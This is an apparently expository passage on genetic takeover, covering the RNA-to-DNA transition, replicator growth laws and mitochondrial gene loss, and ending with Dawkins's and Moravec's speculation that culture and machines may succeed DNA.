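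Enzymes also differ in how widely cells share them. *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA*, by Poole, Horinouchi and colleagues (2014), notes that the main DNA-copying enzymes of bacteria are unrelated to those of archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants). The core of RNA polymerase, by contrast, has a single origin. The machinery that makes proteins is shared even more widely. According to *The selfish ribosome* (2026), about 100 genes occur in all cellular life, and at least 95 of them specify parts of that machinery. Cells therefore seem to have settled on a way to make proteins before settling on a way to copy DNA.

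Biologists disagree about what this implies for the last universal common ancestor, the population from which all present cells descend. *A new LUCApedia database for data-driven research on early evolutionary history* (2025) states that it most likely had a DNA genome. If so, at least one branch of its descendants must have replaced or independently evolved much of the copying machinery. *Natural History of DNA-Dependent DNA Polymerases* (2023) instead infers that DNA originated at least twice among bacteria and once among archaea. Unrelated copying enzymes are not strong evidence for separate origins, because a lineage can change its enzymes without changing what they copy.

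It is also unclear whether proteins came before DNA. Some researchers doubt that any ribozyme could have removed the oxygen from ribose, which suggests protein enzymes had to come first. Others think the machinery for making proteins needs more genetic information than an RNA genome could maintain, which suggests DNA came first. DNA building blocks may also have had simpler sources, including reactions driven by light.

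### Experiments on the first copies into DNA

Samanta and Joyce tested whether RNA could have made the first DNA copies without help from proteins. They took a ribozyme that had evolved in the laboratory to copy RNA and supplied it with DNA building blocks. Although it had not been selected to use them, it added up to 32 in a row along an RNA template. In its initial fast phase, it added about 1.1 DNA units per minute, compared with more than 2 RNA units per minute.

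The ribozyme worked well only on cytosine-rich templates that did not fold up, and it could barely copy from DNA. It could therefore have started the transfer of sequences into DNA but could not have maintained a DNA genome. Samanta and Joyce suggest that short pieces of DNA might at first have protected the ends of RNA genomes. The ability to make DNA would then have been useful immediately, so selection could have preserved and improved it.

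Protein enzymes might also have begun to make DNA by accident. Yukawa, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2021), in *Relaxed Substrate Specificity in Qβ Replicase through Long-Term In Vitro Evolution*, studied a viral RNA-copying enzyme that had evolved through more than 200 rounds of dilution and regrowth in a mixture with no DNA building blocks. Later versions of the enzyme used a chemically labelled DNA building block more readily than the original did. One likely reason is that the ability to reject DNA building blocks gives no advantage when none are present, so mutations can erode it.

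Even when the DNA unit was ten times as abundant as the normal RNA unit, at most about 0.3% of the RNA could be shown to contain it, and the enzyme has not been shown to copy from a DNA template. The result is still useful because it suggests that the copying machinery may have been able to accept a new material before that material existed.

### Why DNA spread

The usual explanation is that DNA replaced RNA because it is more stable. Lazcano (1986), in *Prebiotic Evolution and the Origin of Cells*, argued that cells with RNA genomes and proteins came first, and that selection for more stable genetic information then favoured DNA. The virologist Patrick Forterre objects that this explains why DNA was useful eventually, but not why the first organism with DNA did better than its neighbours. A stable material allows a longer genome, but that doesn't help an organism whose genome is still short.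 Replacing uracil with thymine likewise helps only once an organism has enzymes to repair errors.

Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011), in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, used computer simulations to look for an advantage of DNA that does not depend on stability. Their simulated RNA could both copy other molecules and serve as a template, while the DNA could only serve as a template. They gave DNA no other advantage, and both materials competed for the same supplies.

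Copying takes time in these simulations, and an RNA molecule cannot be copied while it is copying another. A molecule that does less copying therefore leaves more descendants. At the extreme, a parasite copies nothing and is always available to be copied. If copying is left entirely to RNA, selection among the molecules steadily weakens the enzymes they all depend on.

In one version, the molecules occupied a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares and interacted only with their neighbours. Takeuchi and colleagues let an RNA-only population stabilise and then allowed mutations that turned an RNA-making enzyme into a DNA-making one. The population evolved a division of labour, in which one RNA enzyme copied DNA and another made RNA from DNA. This system resisted parasites better because the enzymes no longer had to serve as templates, but it multiplied more slowly because a complete cycle required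 four kinds of molecule instead of one.

The DNA-based system coexisted with the RNA-only replicators on the grid and did not displace them. When the researchers deleted all the RNA-only replicators, the DNA-based system evolved them again.

In the other version, the molecules lived in cell-like compartments. Each compartment grew as its contents multiplied, and then it divided. Here, compartments with DNA did win. Some of these compartments lost their DNA-copying enzyme by chance and grew faster for a while, but their remaining enzymes soon evolved to do less copying, and compartments with DNA displaced them. When the mutation rate was ten times lower, the enzymes deteriorated so slowly that the RNA-only compartments won.

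DNA preserved the enzymes because the cell kept making new ones from it. An RNA molecule that did less copying of other molecules could still leave more RNA copies of itself, but it could not alter the DNA used to make later enzymes. This protection failed when the researchers let the enzymes copy RNA back into DNA, a process called reverse transcription. Reverse transcription may therefore have been essential for moving sequences into DNA but harmful afterward.

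Takeuchi and colleagues also traced which molecules left descendants. In the grid version, DNA made up about 65% of the molecules that carried the sequence of the RNA-making enzyme, but in more than 98% of 200 tests, all the later molecules with that sequence descended from DNA. RNA still acted as the catalyst, but it had almost stopped contributing to future generations.

These results show that a division of labour can be enough to favour DNA, but they don't show that DNA actually arose this way. The simulations assume that DNA building blocks are available and that a single mutation can create a DNA-making enzyme. Under the standard conditions, DNA did not evolve if copying was instantaneous. In a variant where mutations could also change how active the enzymes were, DNA evolved on the grid but not in the compartments.

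Forterre himself proposed that viruses introduced DNA. If early cells had RNA genomes and defended themselves with enzymes that cut up foreign RNA, a virus that converted its genome to DNA would have escaped those enzymes at once, whatever the length of its genome. A report on his talk at the *International Summer School, 'From Genome to Life'* (2002) describes this idea, along with evidence that several enzymes for making and handling DNA evolved more than once. *The ancient Virus World and evolution of cells* describes a fuller scheme, in which the ancestors of bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes each acquired DNA replication from a different virus.

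This would explain why the copying enzymes of bacteria and archaea are unrelated. It also fits the fact that many viruses have their own versions of ribonucleotide reductase and thymidylate synthase, though viruses may have picked up the genes for these enzymes from their hosts. Takeuchi and colleagues object that the proposal requires RNA cells complex enough to have defences, and that such cells may never have existed. *Archaeal DNA replication initiation* (2025) summarises another explanation for the unrelated enzymes. Eugene Koonin suggests that many ways of copying genomes evolved in a primordial pool of genetic elements, and that the successful cell lineages acquired two of them.

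If Forterre is right, the new genetic material came from a parasite, not from the organism whose genes it replaced. It would have spread at first because it harmed that organism, whereas Cairns-Smith's nucleic acids spread because they helped the clay. The two explanations could also be combined. Viruses might have introduced the material for protection, and it might then have spread through cells because it preserved their enzymes.

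### Whether RNA and DNA began together

Some chemists doubt that there was ever a pure RNA genome for DNA to replace. They think the first genetic polymers contained units of both kinds, and that RNA and DNA later separated into specialised roles, in which case no takeover occurred. *The Landscape of the Emergence of Life* reports such an argument from Ramanarayanan Krishnamurthy and his team, who consider a clean switch from pure RNA to pure DNA unrealistic without some way to separate and edit the molecules.

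Chemical support comes from John Sutherland's group. In *Selective prebiotic formation of RNA pyrimidine and DNA purine nucleosides* (2020), Xu, Chmela and colleagues took intermediates from their route to the C and U units of RNA, heated them dry with a relative of adenine, and then applied ultraviolet light. This produced the DNA version of the A unit. Acid treatment turned some of it into a DNA unit containing hypoxanthine, a base that can stand in for G. Together with C and U, these made a four-letter alphabet of two RNA letters and two DNA letters, all of which could survive in the same mixture. They were nucleosides, which lack the phosphate needed to form a chain.

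In *Prebiotic Photochemical Coproduction of Purine Ribo- and Deoxyribonucleosides* (2021), the same group made the RNA and DNA versions of the A unit from one starting compound. Ultraviolet light and sulfite at pH 9 gave about 15% of the RNA form and 43% of the DNA form, counting close precursors of each. The network still did not produce DNA versions of C and U, so its DNA alphabet was incomplete.

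Fang, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of 2′-deoxyribo-purine substrates on nonenzymatic RNA template-directed primer extension*, tested whether such units, if they formed together, could also have worked together. They put DNA units into RNA that copies without enzymes. During copying, the DNA version of the letter G reacted about 1.8 times more slowly than the RNA version, and the DNA version of A about 12 times more slowly. Mixed double strands were also less stable, which could have helped, because strands have to separate before the next round of copying. Fang and colleagues conclude that their results both support and complicate the idea of a mixed beginning.

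A mixture of RNA and DNA units might also have separated into pure RNA and pure DNA without outside help. *The Role of Templating in the Emergence of RNA* notes that double strands of pure RNA or pure DNA hold together better than hybrid or mixed ones, so units of the same kind tend to end up together.

These experiments make a mixed start plausible by showing which units could have formed, but they don't show which ones the first genomes used. Evidence from enzymes still points towards an RNA stage, because RNA polymerase looks older than the present DNA-copying enzymes and cells make their DNA units from RNA units. A supporter of a mixed start could reply that cells evolved this pathway only when the natural supply of DNA units ran out. A takeover from RNA remains the best supported account, though it is less secure than it seemed before 2020.

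### Possible predecessors of RNA

If RNA was too hard to make on the early Earth, it may itself have replaced something simpler. One candidate is peptide nucleic acid (PNA), which has the usual bases but a backbone without sugar or phosphate. Another is threose nucleic acid (TNA), whose sugar has four carbon atoms instead of the five in RNA's sugar, ribose. Both can pair with RNA.

Chemists continue to add candidates. Roberts, Szabla and colleagues (2018), in *Selective prebiotic conversion of pyrimidine and purine anhydronucleosides*, made all four standard letters of arabinonucleic acid, a polymer whose sugar differs from ribose only in the orientation of one hydroxyl group. Roche, Nedumpurath and colleagues (2023), in *One-Pot Formation of Pairing Proto-RNA Nucleotides and Their Supramolecular Assemblies*, replaced the standard bases with two simpler ring-shaped molecules, barbituric acid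 and melamine, combining them with a ribose phosphate in a single reaction. The products can pair in water as separate units, unlike the units of modern RNA.

Sequences can pass between some of these materials. In 1995 Orgel and his colleagues showed that short strands of PNA could act as templates for making RNA, and RNA for making PNA, without enzymes. In 2012 Philipp Holliger's laboratory reported engineered protein enzymes that copied sequences from DNA into six synthetic polymers, including TNA and arabinonucleic acid, and back into DNA. The PNA experiments are more relevant to the origin of life because an early organism would have had nothing like those enzymes. However, they used only short and very simple sequences.

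Even if the copying worked, RNA would have needed some advantage to spread. *Origin of Life: The Point of No Return* argues that a polymer that already copied itself accurately would have been unlikely to give way to RNA. This objection is serious if RNA's only advantage was better copying, but weaker if RNA was first useful for something else, such as catalysis. Another objection, from Higgs, is that a ribozyme's sequence would fold differently on another backbone, so a copied sequence might lose its function.

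### Copying the old sequences or starting without them

DNA avoids Higgs's problem because cells copy its sequences back into RNA before using them. A ribozyme gene stored as DNA does not have to fold or catalyse anything, because the RNA transcribed from it folds as it did before. The organism can therefore change its storage material without reinventing its working parts. A change from PNA to RNA could have gone as smoothly only if the organism could still make working PNA from its RNA copies, or if the sequences happened to work in both materials.

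In Cairns-Smith's takeover, no sequence passes from clay to nucleic acid, so the new genes have to evolve a replacement for each of the old system's functions, which takes much longer than copying. Copying works only if the two materials match closely enough for one to serve as a template for the other, as the bases in RNA and DNA do. Both cases count as genetic takeover because the definition does not require the old information to survive.

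### What becomes of the old system

In Cairns-Smith's theory, organisms discarded clay altogether once they could do without it. DNA has taken over the storage of genetic information in cells, though many viruses still have RNA genomes. All cells still need RNA to read their genes and make their proteins, so the change from RNA to DNA is unfinished by the standard of Cairns-Smith's five stages.

Mitochondria, the compartments in which most eukaryotic cells release energy from food, descend from a bacterium that was absorbed into another cell. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but human mitochondrial DNA has 37, of which only 13 specify proteins. A human mitochondrion uses more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and genes in the cell's nucleus specify nearly all of them. Even the single-celled organism *Reclinomonas americana*, which has kept an unusually large number of mitochondrial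 genes, has only 97.

Some of the missing genes disappeared because the bacterium no longer needed them inside its host. Others moved to the nucleus. A piece of mitochondrial DNA occasionally ends up there and may become part of a chromosome. If the cell can use that copy to make the protein and send it back to the mitochondrion, the original gene is redundant and can be lost. Many proteins in the mitochondrion come from genes that the bacterium never had. In a few organisms, such as the gut parasite *Giardia*, the remnants of mitochondria have no DNA left.

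This is not a genetic takeover in the strict sense, because the genes were DNA both before and after they moved. But control shifted to the nucleus, which now holds nearly all the instructions for building the bacterium's descendants. These descendants still grow and divide inside human cells, though they can no longer live on their own.

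## What makes a replacement gradual or abrupt

Mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus a few at a time, over many generations, in cells that kept dividing. People use "gradual" to mean any of these three things, but a replacement can have some of them without the others.

### Three meanings of "gradual"

A process can be gradual because its steps are small, because it lasts a long time, or because nothing breaks the line of descent. For example, a town might replace 1,000 gas street lamps with electric ones. If one crew swaps one lamp a day, the work takes nearly three years. With 100 crews working at that rate, it takes ten days, though each step is just as small. The town could also spend 30 years building an electric network and then switch every street over in one evening, which would be slow overall but include one very large step. The streets stay lit in all three cases, which corresponds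 to an unbroken line of descent.

Cairns-Smith's rope illustrates this kind of continuity but not how long a replacement takes, since the rope would hold whether the hemp ran out over ten metres or ten kilometres. *Genetic Takeover* likewise argues that a takeover can change the genes dramatically "without violating pure Darwinian gradualism", which is a claim about steps and continuity, not duration.

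In *Cybernetic Origins of Replication*, Bloch calls a change in the most fundamental thing that evolves a "vehicle switch", such as the change from clay to nucleic acid or from RNA to DNA. He thinks the modern way of copying DNA must have evolved in small steps. Yet he also calls discontinuity inherent in evolution, because a new source of control often has no earlier connection with what it comes to control. These views are compatible. If nucleic acids began as ties for clay crystals, every improvement to them could have been slight, and the eventual change in what controlled the organism would still have been radical.

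### What the dates allow

If the early takeovers occurred, they probably happened between the origin of life and the last universal common ancestor. Dates for those two points therefore limit how long the takeovers could have lasted.

*The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) sets the earlier end at the impact that formed the Moon about 4.51 billion years ago, which would have sterilised the planet. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* uses a later limit, the oldest evidence of liquid water, at 4.40 billion years ago. *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World* models how meteorite impacts heated the Earth's crust, finds that sterilising events were frequent until about 4.4 billion years ago, and puts the RNA world at about 4.33 billion years ago. This last date depends on when RNA and related molecules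 could have survived near the surface, not on direct evidence that they were there.

The later end comes from molecular clocks, which estimate time from the differences between related genes. Moody and colleagues used five pairs of genes, each produced by a duplication before the common ancestor lived. Both genes in a pair record the same later branchings of the tree of life, so each fossil date can calibrate the clock twice. They estimate that the common ancestor lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion, or 3.94 to 4.52 billion on their broadest estimate.

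Other clocks give different dates. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* dates the common ancestor to between 4.38 and 4.39 billion years ago, close to the maximum age it allows. *ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life* gives an average of 4.46 billion years and cites other studies whose ranges extend to as recently as 3.42 billion. It attributes much of the spread to the maximum age that each team allows for the root of the tree, so the estimates depend partly on the researchers' assumptions.

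The gap between the two ends could be almost any length. An RNA world 4.33 billion years ago and a common ancestor 4.2 billion years ago are 130 million years apart. But if the common ancestor lived 4.39 or 4.38 billion years ago, it came only 10 or 20 million years after the first evidence of water. It would then also be older than the proposed RNA world, so at least one of those two dates is wrong.

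Much more than a change of genetic material must have happened in this period, however long it lasted. Moody and colleagues infer that the common ancestor, much like a modern bacterium, had a genome of at least 2.5 million base pairs and made about 2,600 kinds of protein. If DNA arose separately in bacteria and archaea, as researchers inferred in one study of DNA-copying enzymes, the change from RNA to DNA came after the common ancestor and falls outside this period.

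Nobody has measured the speed of any early takeover. Better dates would not reveal it, because they would fit a takeover that lasted a thousand years as well as one that lasted ten million. Rocks are unlikely to help either, since no record remains of the environmental conditions in which life emerged, as Westall (2025) points out in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*. Anything we can say about the speed comes from the mathematics of competition.

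### How a steady advantage can look sudden

Suppose that an old replicator grows at a rate r per generation and a new one at a rate r + s, where s is the selection coefficient. After t generations, the old population has grown by a factor of e^(rt) and the new one by a factor of e^((r+s)t), so the ratio of new to old has grown by a factor of e^(st). Because r cancels, the ratio grows at the same rate whether both populations are expanding or shrinking.

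Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) note in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* that even when growth rates depend on crowding or food, the difference between them at any moment still determines how fast the ratio is changing. If that difference, s, stays constant, the simple formula applies throughout.

If a newcomer with an advantage of 1% per generation (s = 0.01) starts as one individual in a million, the ratio of new to old must rise about 10,100-fold for it to reach 1% of the population. This takes ln(10,100)/0.01 ≈ 922 generations. Going from 1% to 99% takes another 919 generations, as the ratio rises 9,801-fold from 1:99 to 99:1.

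The first half of the replacement is therefore nearly invisible. An observer who examined 100 individuals at random would be more likely than not to miss the newcomer until about generation 885. The newcomer reaches 10% at generation 1,162 and 90% at generation 1,601, so most of the visible change takes place in 439 generations. This happens even though its advantage stays at 1% throughout and it crosses no threshold.

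The time needed is inversely proportional to s, so an advantage of 10% would shorten each half to about 92 generations. The starting share matters much less. Starting at one in a billion, a thousand times rarer than in the original example, would add only 691 generations. The formula assumes regular growth, but a real newcomer that begins as a single copy may disappear by chance even if it is better, and might have to arise several times before it spreads.

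In Cairns-Smith's scenario, the competitors are organisms that differ in which genes do which jobs, not loose clay crystals and nucleic acids. Each time new genes take over a function, organisms with the improvement have to spread through the population. If a takeover involved 100 such improvements, each with a 1% advantage, and each began to spread only once the last had reached 99%, they would take about 184,000 generations to spread. At one generation a year, that is 184,000 years, which is short even compared with a gap of ten million years, so most of a long takeover would have been spent waiting for useful variants to appear. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the number of improvements or the generation time.

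### When rarity is an advantage

The example also assumed that a replicator's growth per copy doesn't depend on how common it already is. More generally, a replicator's population grows at a rate k·x^p, where x is the amount of the replicator and k is its efficiency. The example's assumption corresponds to p = 1, which gives exponential growth. As the replicator becomes more common, each copy contributes less to growth if p is below 1 and more if p is above 1.

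Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster drew these distinctions in their work on the origin of life, and Eörs Szathmáry worked out what each law implies for competition. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) summarises the results, then proposes that banks should pay interest with p slightly below 1.

Chemists have observed growth with p = 1/2, which is called parabolic. In 1986 Günter von Kiedrowski made a six-letter piece of DNA that helped join two three-letter pieces into another copy of itself. Its growth was parabolic rather than exponential because finished copies stuck together in pairs, and a paired strand cannot serve as a template. The ribozyme QT45 has much the same problem.

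When most strands are in pairs, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the total number of strands, because only single strands can be copied. Two single strands have to meet to form a pair, so the number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of single strands. The number of single strands is therefore proportional to the square root of the total.

This changes the result of competition. With p = 1/2, growth per copy is k/√x. If two replicators share a limited total, their shares stop changing when their growth per copy is equal. The ratio of their amounts is then the square of the ratio of their efficiencies. A newcomer twice as efficient as the existing replicator therefore ends up four times as common, with 80% of the total, while one half as efficient settles at 20%.

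*Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) shows that under parabolic growth a new type can always invade, however rare it is at first. At a share of one in a million, each copy reproduces 1,000 times as fast as it would if its type filled the whole population. A parabolic replacement therefore begins very quickly but never finishes, an outcome Szathmáry called "survival of everybody".

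In 1999 Shneior Lifson and Hanna Lifson challenged this conclusion, arguing that coexistence vanishes once the model allows for molecules that break down. Meszéna and Szathmáry, one of whom was defending his own result, explain that this depends on which strands decay. If only single strands decay, pairing delays copying but also protects the strand, so over its lifetime a strand spends as long in the single state and leaves as many copies as it would without pairing. The faster copier then displaces the slower one. If paired strands decay too, crowding reduces the number of copies a strand leaves before it breaks down, so a slower copier can survive by being rare.

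Meszéna and Szathmáry add that coexistence requires strands to pair mainly with their own kind. If different types pair with each other just as readily, crowding limits a rare type as much as a common one, and the fitter type wins.

*The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) finds further limits on coexistence. It models single and paired strands separately instead of assuming the square-root law. Under that law, growth per copy rises without limit as a type becomes rarer, so no type can ever die out. In reality, very rare strands hardly ever meet a partner, so their growth per copy levels off at an ordinary exponential rate. A newcomer can enter only if this maximum rate exceeds the rate at which the existing community is growing. Several types can still coexist, but only within a limited range of growth rates.

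Parabolic replicators can coexist if they pair with their own kind, are crowded enough, and decay both when paired and when single. "Survival of everybody" was too strong a claim, but the Lifsons' objection doesn't show that only the fittest survive.

### A change of growth law in the middle of a takeover

Kovács and colleagues also added a replicator that grows exponentially because its loose strands do not pair up again. Every increase in the total amount of replicators went to this type, while the amounts of the parabolic types stayed the same. This could happen even when the exponential type copied more slowly: in a simulated community of ten, its copying rate was 3.6, while the five types able to persist beside it had rates from 4 to 5. If conditions fluctuate, the parabolic types may die out by chance because they make up such a small part of the community.

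*On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (Sakref and Rivoire, 2023) shows that a parabolic replicator can keep an exponential one out, but only if the inflow contains little enough raw material. Suppose the exponential type needs a raw material concentration of at least 1 unit to survive, and the parabolic type has twice its rate constant. If the inflow contains less than 5 units, the parabolic type leaves too little raw material and the exponential type disappears. Above 5 units, everything extra goes to the exponential type. With 10 units, the model gives 5 units of the exponential type and 4 of the parabolic. With 100 units, it gives 95 and 4.

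If the surroundings grew steadily richer, a newcomer that at first could not survive could come to make up 96% of the population without any change in either replicator, so studying the replicators alone would not reveal the cause.

The growth law can also change because the newcomer itself improves. Schuster and Stadler (2007), in *Early Replicons*, explain that simple RNA viruses grow exponentially because an enzyme keeps the old and new strands apart during copying. Early nucleic acids without such an enzyme would probably have grown parabolically and shared the available material with their rivals. Once a lineage could separate its strands, it could have grown exponentially too. That one improvement could have ended a long coexistence in rapid replacement, even though it had little to do with what the nucleic acids did for the organism.

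### When being common is an advantage

With p = 2, growth per copy increases with the number of copies. This hyperbolic growth arises when replicators have to meet to reproduce. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry cite Vito Volterra's 1938 observation that the same applies to sexual species, whose males and females must find each other.

Eigen and Schuster (1978), in *The Hypercycle*, analysed a ring of chemical replicators in which each helps to copy the next and the last helps to copy the first. The more copies there are of one member, the more help the next one gets. In the simplest model of competition between such rings, each ring grows at a rate proportional to the square of its amount.

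When growth per copy is k·x, where k is a replicator's efficiency and x is its amount, a newcomer gains ground only if its k·x is greater than the incumbent's. At a share of 0.1%, it must be more than 999 times as efficient, because the incumbent is 999 times as common. A newcomer that is twice as efficient must start with more than a third of the population to drive the incumbent extinct, and it dies out if it starts with less.

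Change is slow near the threshold. If the incumbent's efficiency is 1 and the newcomer's is 2, the newcomer's growth rate exceeds the incumbent's by 2x − (1 − x), or 3x − 1, where x is the newcomer's share. This advantage is 0.02 at a share of 34% and 0.5 at a share of 50%. The replacement accelerates because the advantage grows as the newcomer spreads, whereas under exponential growth the advantage would stay constant.

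Eigen and Schuster called the outcome "once-for-ever" selection. *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) reports that Eigen and Schuster used it to explain why all life has essentially one genetic code and uses molecules of one handedness. In their account, the first version to become common would have kept out later ones, even much better ones. The chemical evidence for this is thin. A 2012 experiment produced a cooperating network of RNA fragments, but Szostak and colleagues point out that the network was not a hypercycle. Sakref and Rivoire know of no experiment that has shown a chemical replicator growing faster than exponentially.

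If the law did apply, a newcomer might still get past the threshold by first becoming common in one isolated place, since only its share among the replicators it meets matters. The first of Cairns-Smith's five stages suggests another way. There, the old system makes the new material, so the newcomer doesn't depend on its own copying to become common.

A small extension of the model shows how much it matters whether the old type also produces the new one. In this version, both types follow the p = 2 law, the newcomer is twice as efficient, and each old replicator also produces new ones at a rate m, where 1 is the rate at which the old type copies itself when it is alone. The newcomer's share x stops changing when 3x² − (1 + m)x + m = 0. If m is 0.05, a newcomer that starts from nothing settles at about 6%. If m is 0.10, it settles at about 17%. If m is 0.11, the equation has no real solution,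 and the newcomer's share rises until the old type is gone.

If the old system's production of the newcomer rises from 10% to 11%, the newcomer thus replaces it completely instead of remaining a permanent minority. The change is also hard to reverse. Once the newcomer makes up more than a third of the population, it takes over even if the old system stops making it. No known takeover has been shown to work this way, but the model shows how a gradual change in an old system's behaviour could have an abrupt result.

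### How dependence delays the end

In these models, each replicator can survive without the other. During most of a genetic takeover, the new replicator cannot survive alone because the old system still performs some of the functions it needs. Selection may favour new genes for one function after another, but an organism that lost its old genes too early would die.

Suppose survival depends on 100 functions and the new genes have taken over 99 of them. Losing the old system would still be as fatal as it was at the start. Likewise, the town with the gas lamps must keep the gasworks running even for a single remaining lamp. The old system could therefore have remained indispensable long after it had become a minor part of the organism.

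Dependence on the old genes also holds back new genes that multiply too fast. If the new genes crowded out the old ones before they could do the same work, they would kill the organisms that carried both and disappear with them. So until the new genes can function independently, selection between organisms tends to preserve the old system, however well the new genes replicate.

An old replicator may keep its last few functions for a very long time. Cells still need RNA, and human mitochondria still have a few genes of their own. One reason may be that the easy replacements tend to happen first, leaving the hard ones for last.

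When new genes take over the last essential function, the old ones are no longer needed and become a burden. *Genetic Takeover* compares the original genetic machinery to a booster rocket, which a spacecraft drops as dead weight. The comparison fits this last stage better than the earlier ones, when the old machinery is still needed.

The selection equation gives a rough estimate of how quickly the old system could then disappear. If maintaining it reduces an organism's growth rate by 0.2 per generation, organisms without it go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 46 generations. If the reduction is only 0.001, they need about 9,200. Losing the last shared function thus makes a quick end possible but doesn't guarantee one. An old system that barely slows growth could linger while mutations slowly damaged its unused genes.

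Independence from clay could also speed up the end of the takeover by opening new habitats. Clay organisms could live only where water kept depositing clay. The first lineage that did not need clay could have spread to other places, where it would have had no competition from its older relatives.

A count of replaced functions would give little warning that a lineage was about to become independent of clay, since the step from 99 to 100 looks like every step before it. But if the water changed and dissolved all the clay, every organism with nucleic acid genes would die if this happened just before the last step, while the independent lineage would survive if it happened just after.

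## Proposals that culture and machines are the next replicator

Dawkins suggested in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that a new genetic takeover might be starting, billions of years after any that happened early in the history of life. He had argued in *The Selfish Gene* that genes are not the only replicators. Units of culture, which he called memes, pass between people by imitation, and some spread more than others. They include tunes, skills, beliefs and ways of making things. Memes can exist only in brains and in things that brains produce, such as books and computers, but they change many orders of magnitude faster than DNA. Dawkins thought it conceivable that they would leave DNA far behind, with computers in the lead.

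Dawkins then imagined intelligent computers of the distant future wondering how they began. A robot Cairns-Smith writes a book called *Electronic Takeover*, which identifies DNA as an early replicator that electronics displaced. Dawkins called this story science fiction. In it, the computers themselves succeed DNA, whereas in his original suggestion culture does, and computers only help it to spread. Later writers have often treated the two ideas as one, though they lead to different conclusions.

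The idea that machines might succeed living things is older than Cairns-Smith's theory. J. D. Bernal wrote about self-reproducing machines in 1929, and Dick's *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* traces discussion of intelligence "beyond flesh and blood" elsewhere in the universe back to 1966. Cairns-Smith's theory added a mechanism, in which the old system makes its own replacement because the replacement is useful.

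### Moravec's argument

In September 1987, researchers met at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for the first conference on artificial life, the study of man-made systems that behave like living ones. The speakers included Cairns-Smith, Dawkins and Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec called his talk "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway". According to Yaeger's *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987), Moravec began with cultural evolution and then estimated when computers would match human intelligence. He put the argument near the start of his book *Mind Children* (1988) and published a chapter with the same title as the talk in 1989.

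In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec describes learning as a faster kind of evolution. An animal that learns stores information in the connections between its nerve cells, so it can try something new without growing a new body each time. What it learns is lost when it dies, unless other animals can pick it up by example or, in our case, through language. Information can then outlive the person who discovered it without entering the genes. For example, people who move to a colder climate don't have to evolve thicker hair, because others already know how to make coats.

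Humans therefore depend on two stores of inherited information, and Moravec points out that the one outside the genes is growing rapidly. It still needs people, who have to be born and taught before they can pass it on, but machines do more of the maintaining and extending every year. Moravec expects that machines will eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. At that point, he writes, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Culture will then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and DNA will be "out of a job". This is the last of Cairns-Smith's five stages, in which the new system runs without the old one.

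Of Moravec's three conditions, maintenance and reproduction determine whether culture could survive without people, and improvement determines whether it would go on evolving afterwards. Machines that could build and repair everything they needed would therefore make culture independent of us, even if they never improved. The takeover would not be complete if machines could design excellent successors but still relied on people to keep the power stations running.

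To estimate when machines might get this far, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It sends about a million signals to the brain, each updated ten times a second, and a computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to compute each update. He therefore estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions per second. The cost of computing had been falling 1,000-fold every 20 years. At that rate, he expected a supercomputer to reach this speed in a little over 20 years and a personal computer in 40.

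Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations per second in the early 2000s, sooner than he had predicted, but nobody could make them think like people. His hardware estimate was reasonable, but human-like thought required more than speed. This affects his timetable more than his argument about inheritance, which would be the same even if the machines took another 300 years.

Moravec thought that people could survive the end of DNA. In one of his scenarios, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the whole mind is running on a computer. This resembles Cairns-Smith's rope, in which sisal takes over from hemp while the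 rope continues to hold. The analogy can't show whether the mind in the computer would be the same person.

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec writes that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. Both descriptions fit because he counts culture as part of what humans are. Someone who defines humanity as a biological species would accept only the first description.

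### Machines with their own heredity

In *Artificial Life* (1990), Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that new organisms would probably appear within 50 to 100 years. People would design them at first, but they would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Each machine's genetic material would be its own blueprint, stored in a form that a computer could read and edit.

Evolution would then work differently. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have offspring with longer necks. Genes do not work this way, but culture does, because people can teach what they have learned. Farmer and Belin imagine a giraffe that realises its offspring would benefit from longer necks and alters their genes. An intelligent machine could alter its blueprints in the same way without waiting for a lucky mutation, so Farmer and Belin expect such organisms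 to change extremely quickly.

Farmer and Belin thought that people would be the first to edit machines' blueprints, for commercial reasons. Engineers already do this with cars, revising the blueprints from one model to the next. Farmer and Belin call it symbiosis when one species edits another's blueprints to the benefit of both. As the machines became more intelligent, they could take over the editing. No step requires anyone to want machines to be independent.

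Selection still acts on things that people design deliberately. Engineers change a car's design on purpose, but buyers still affect which designs a factory keeps producing. A blueprint can therefore be a replicator even if every change to it is intentional.

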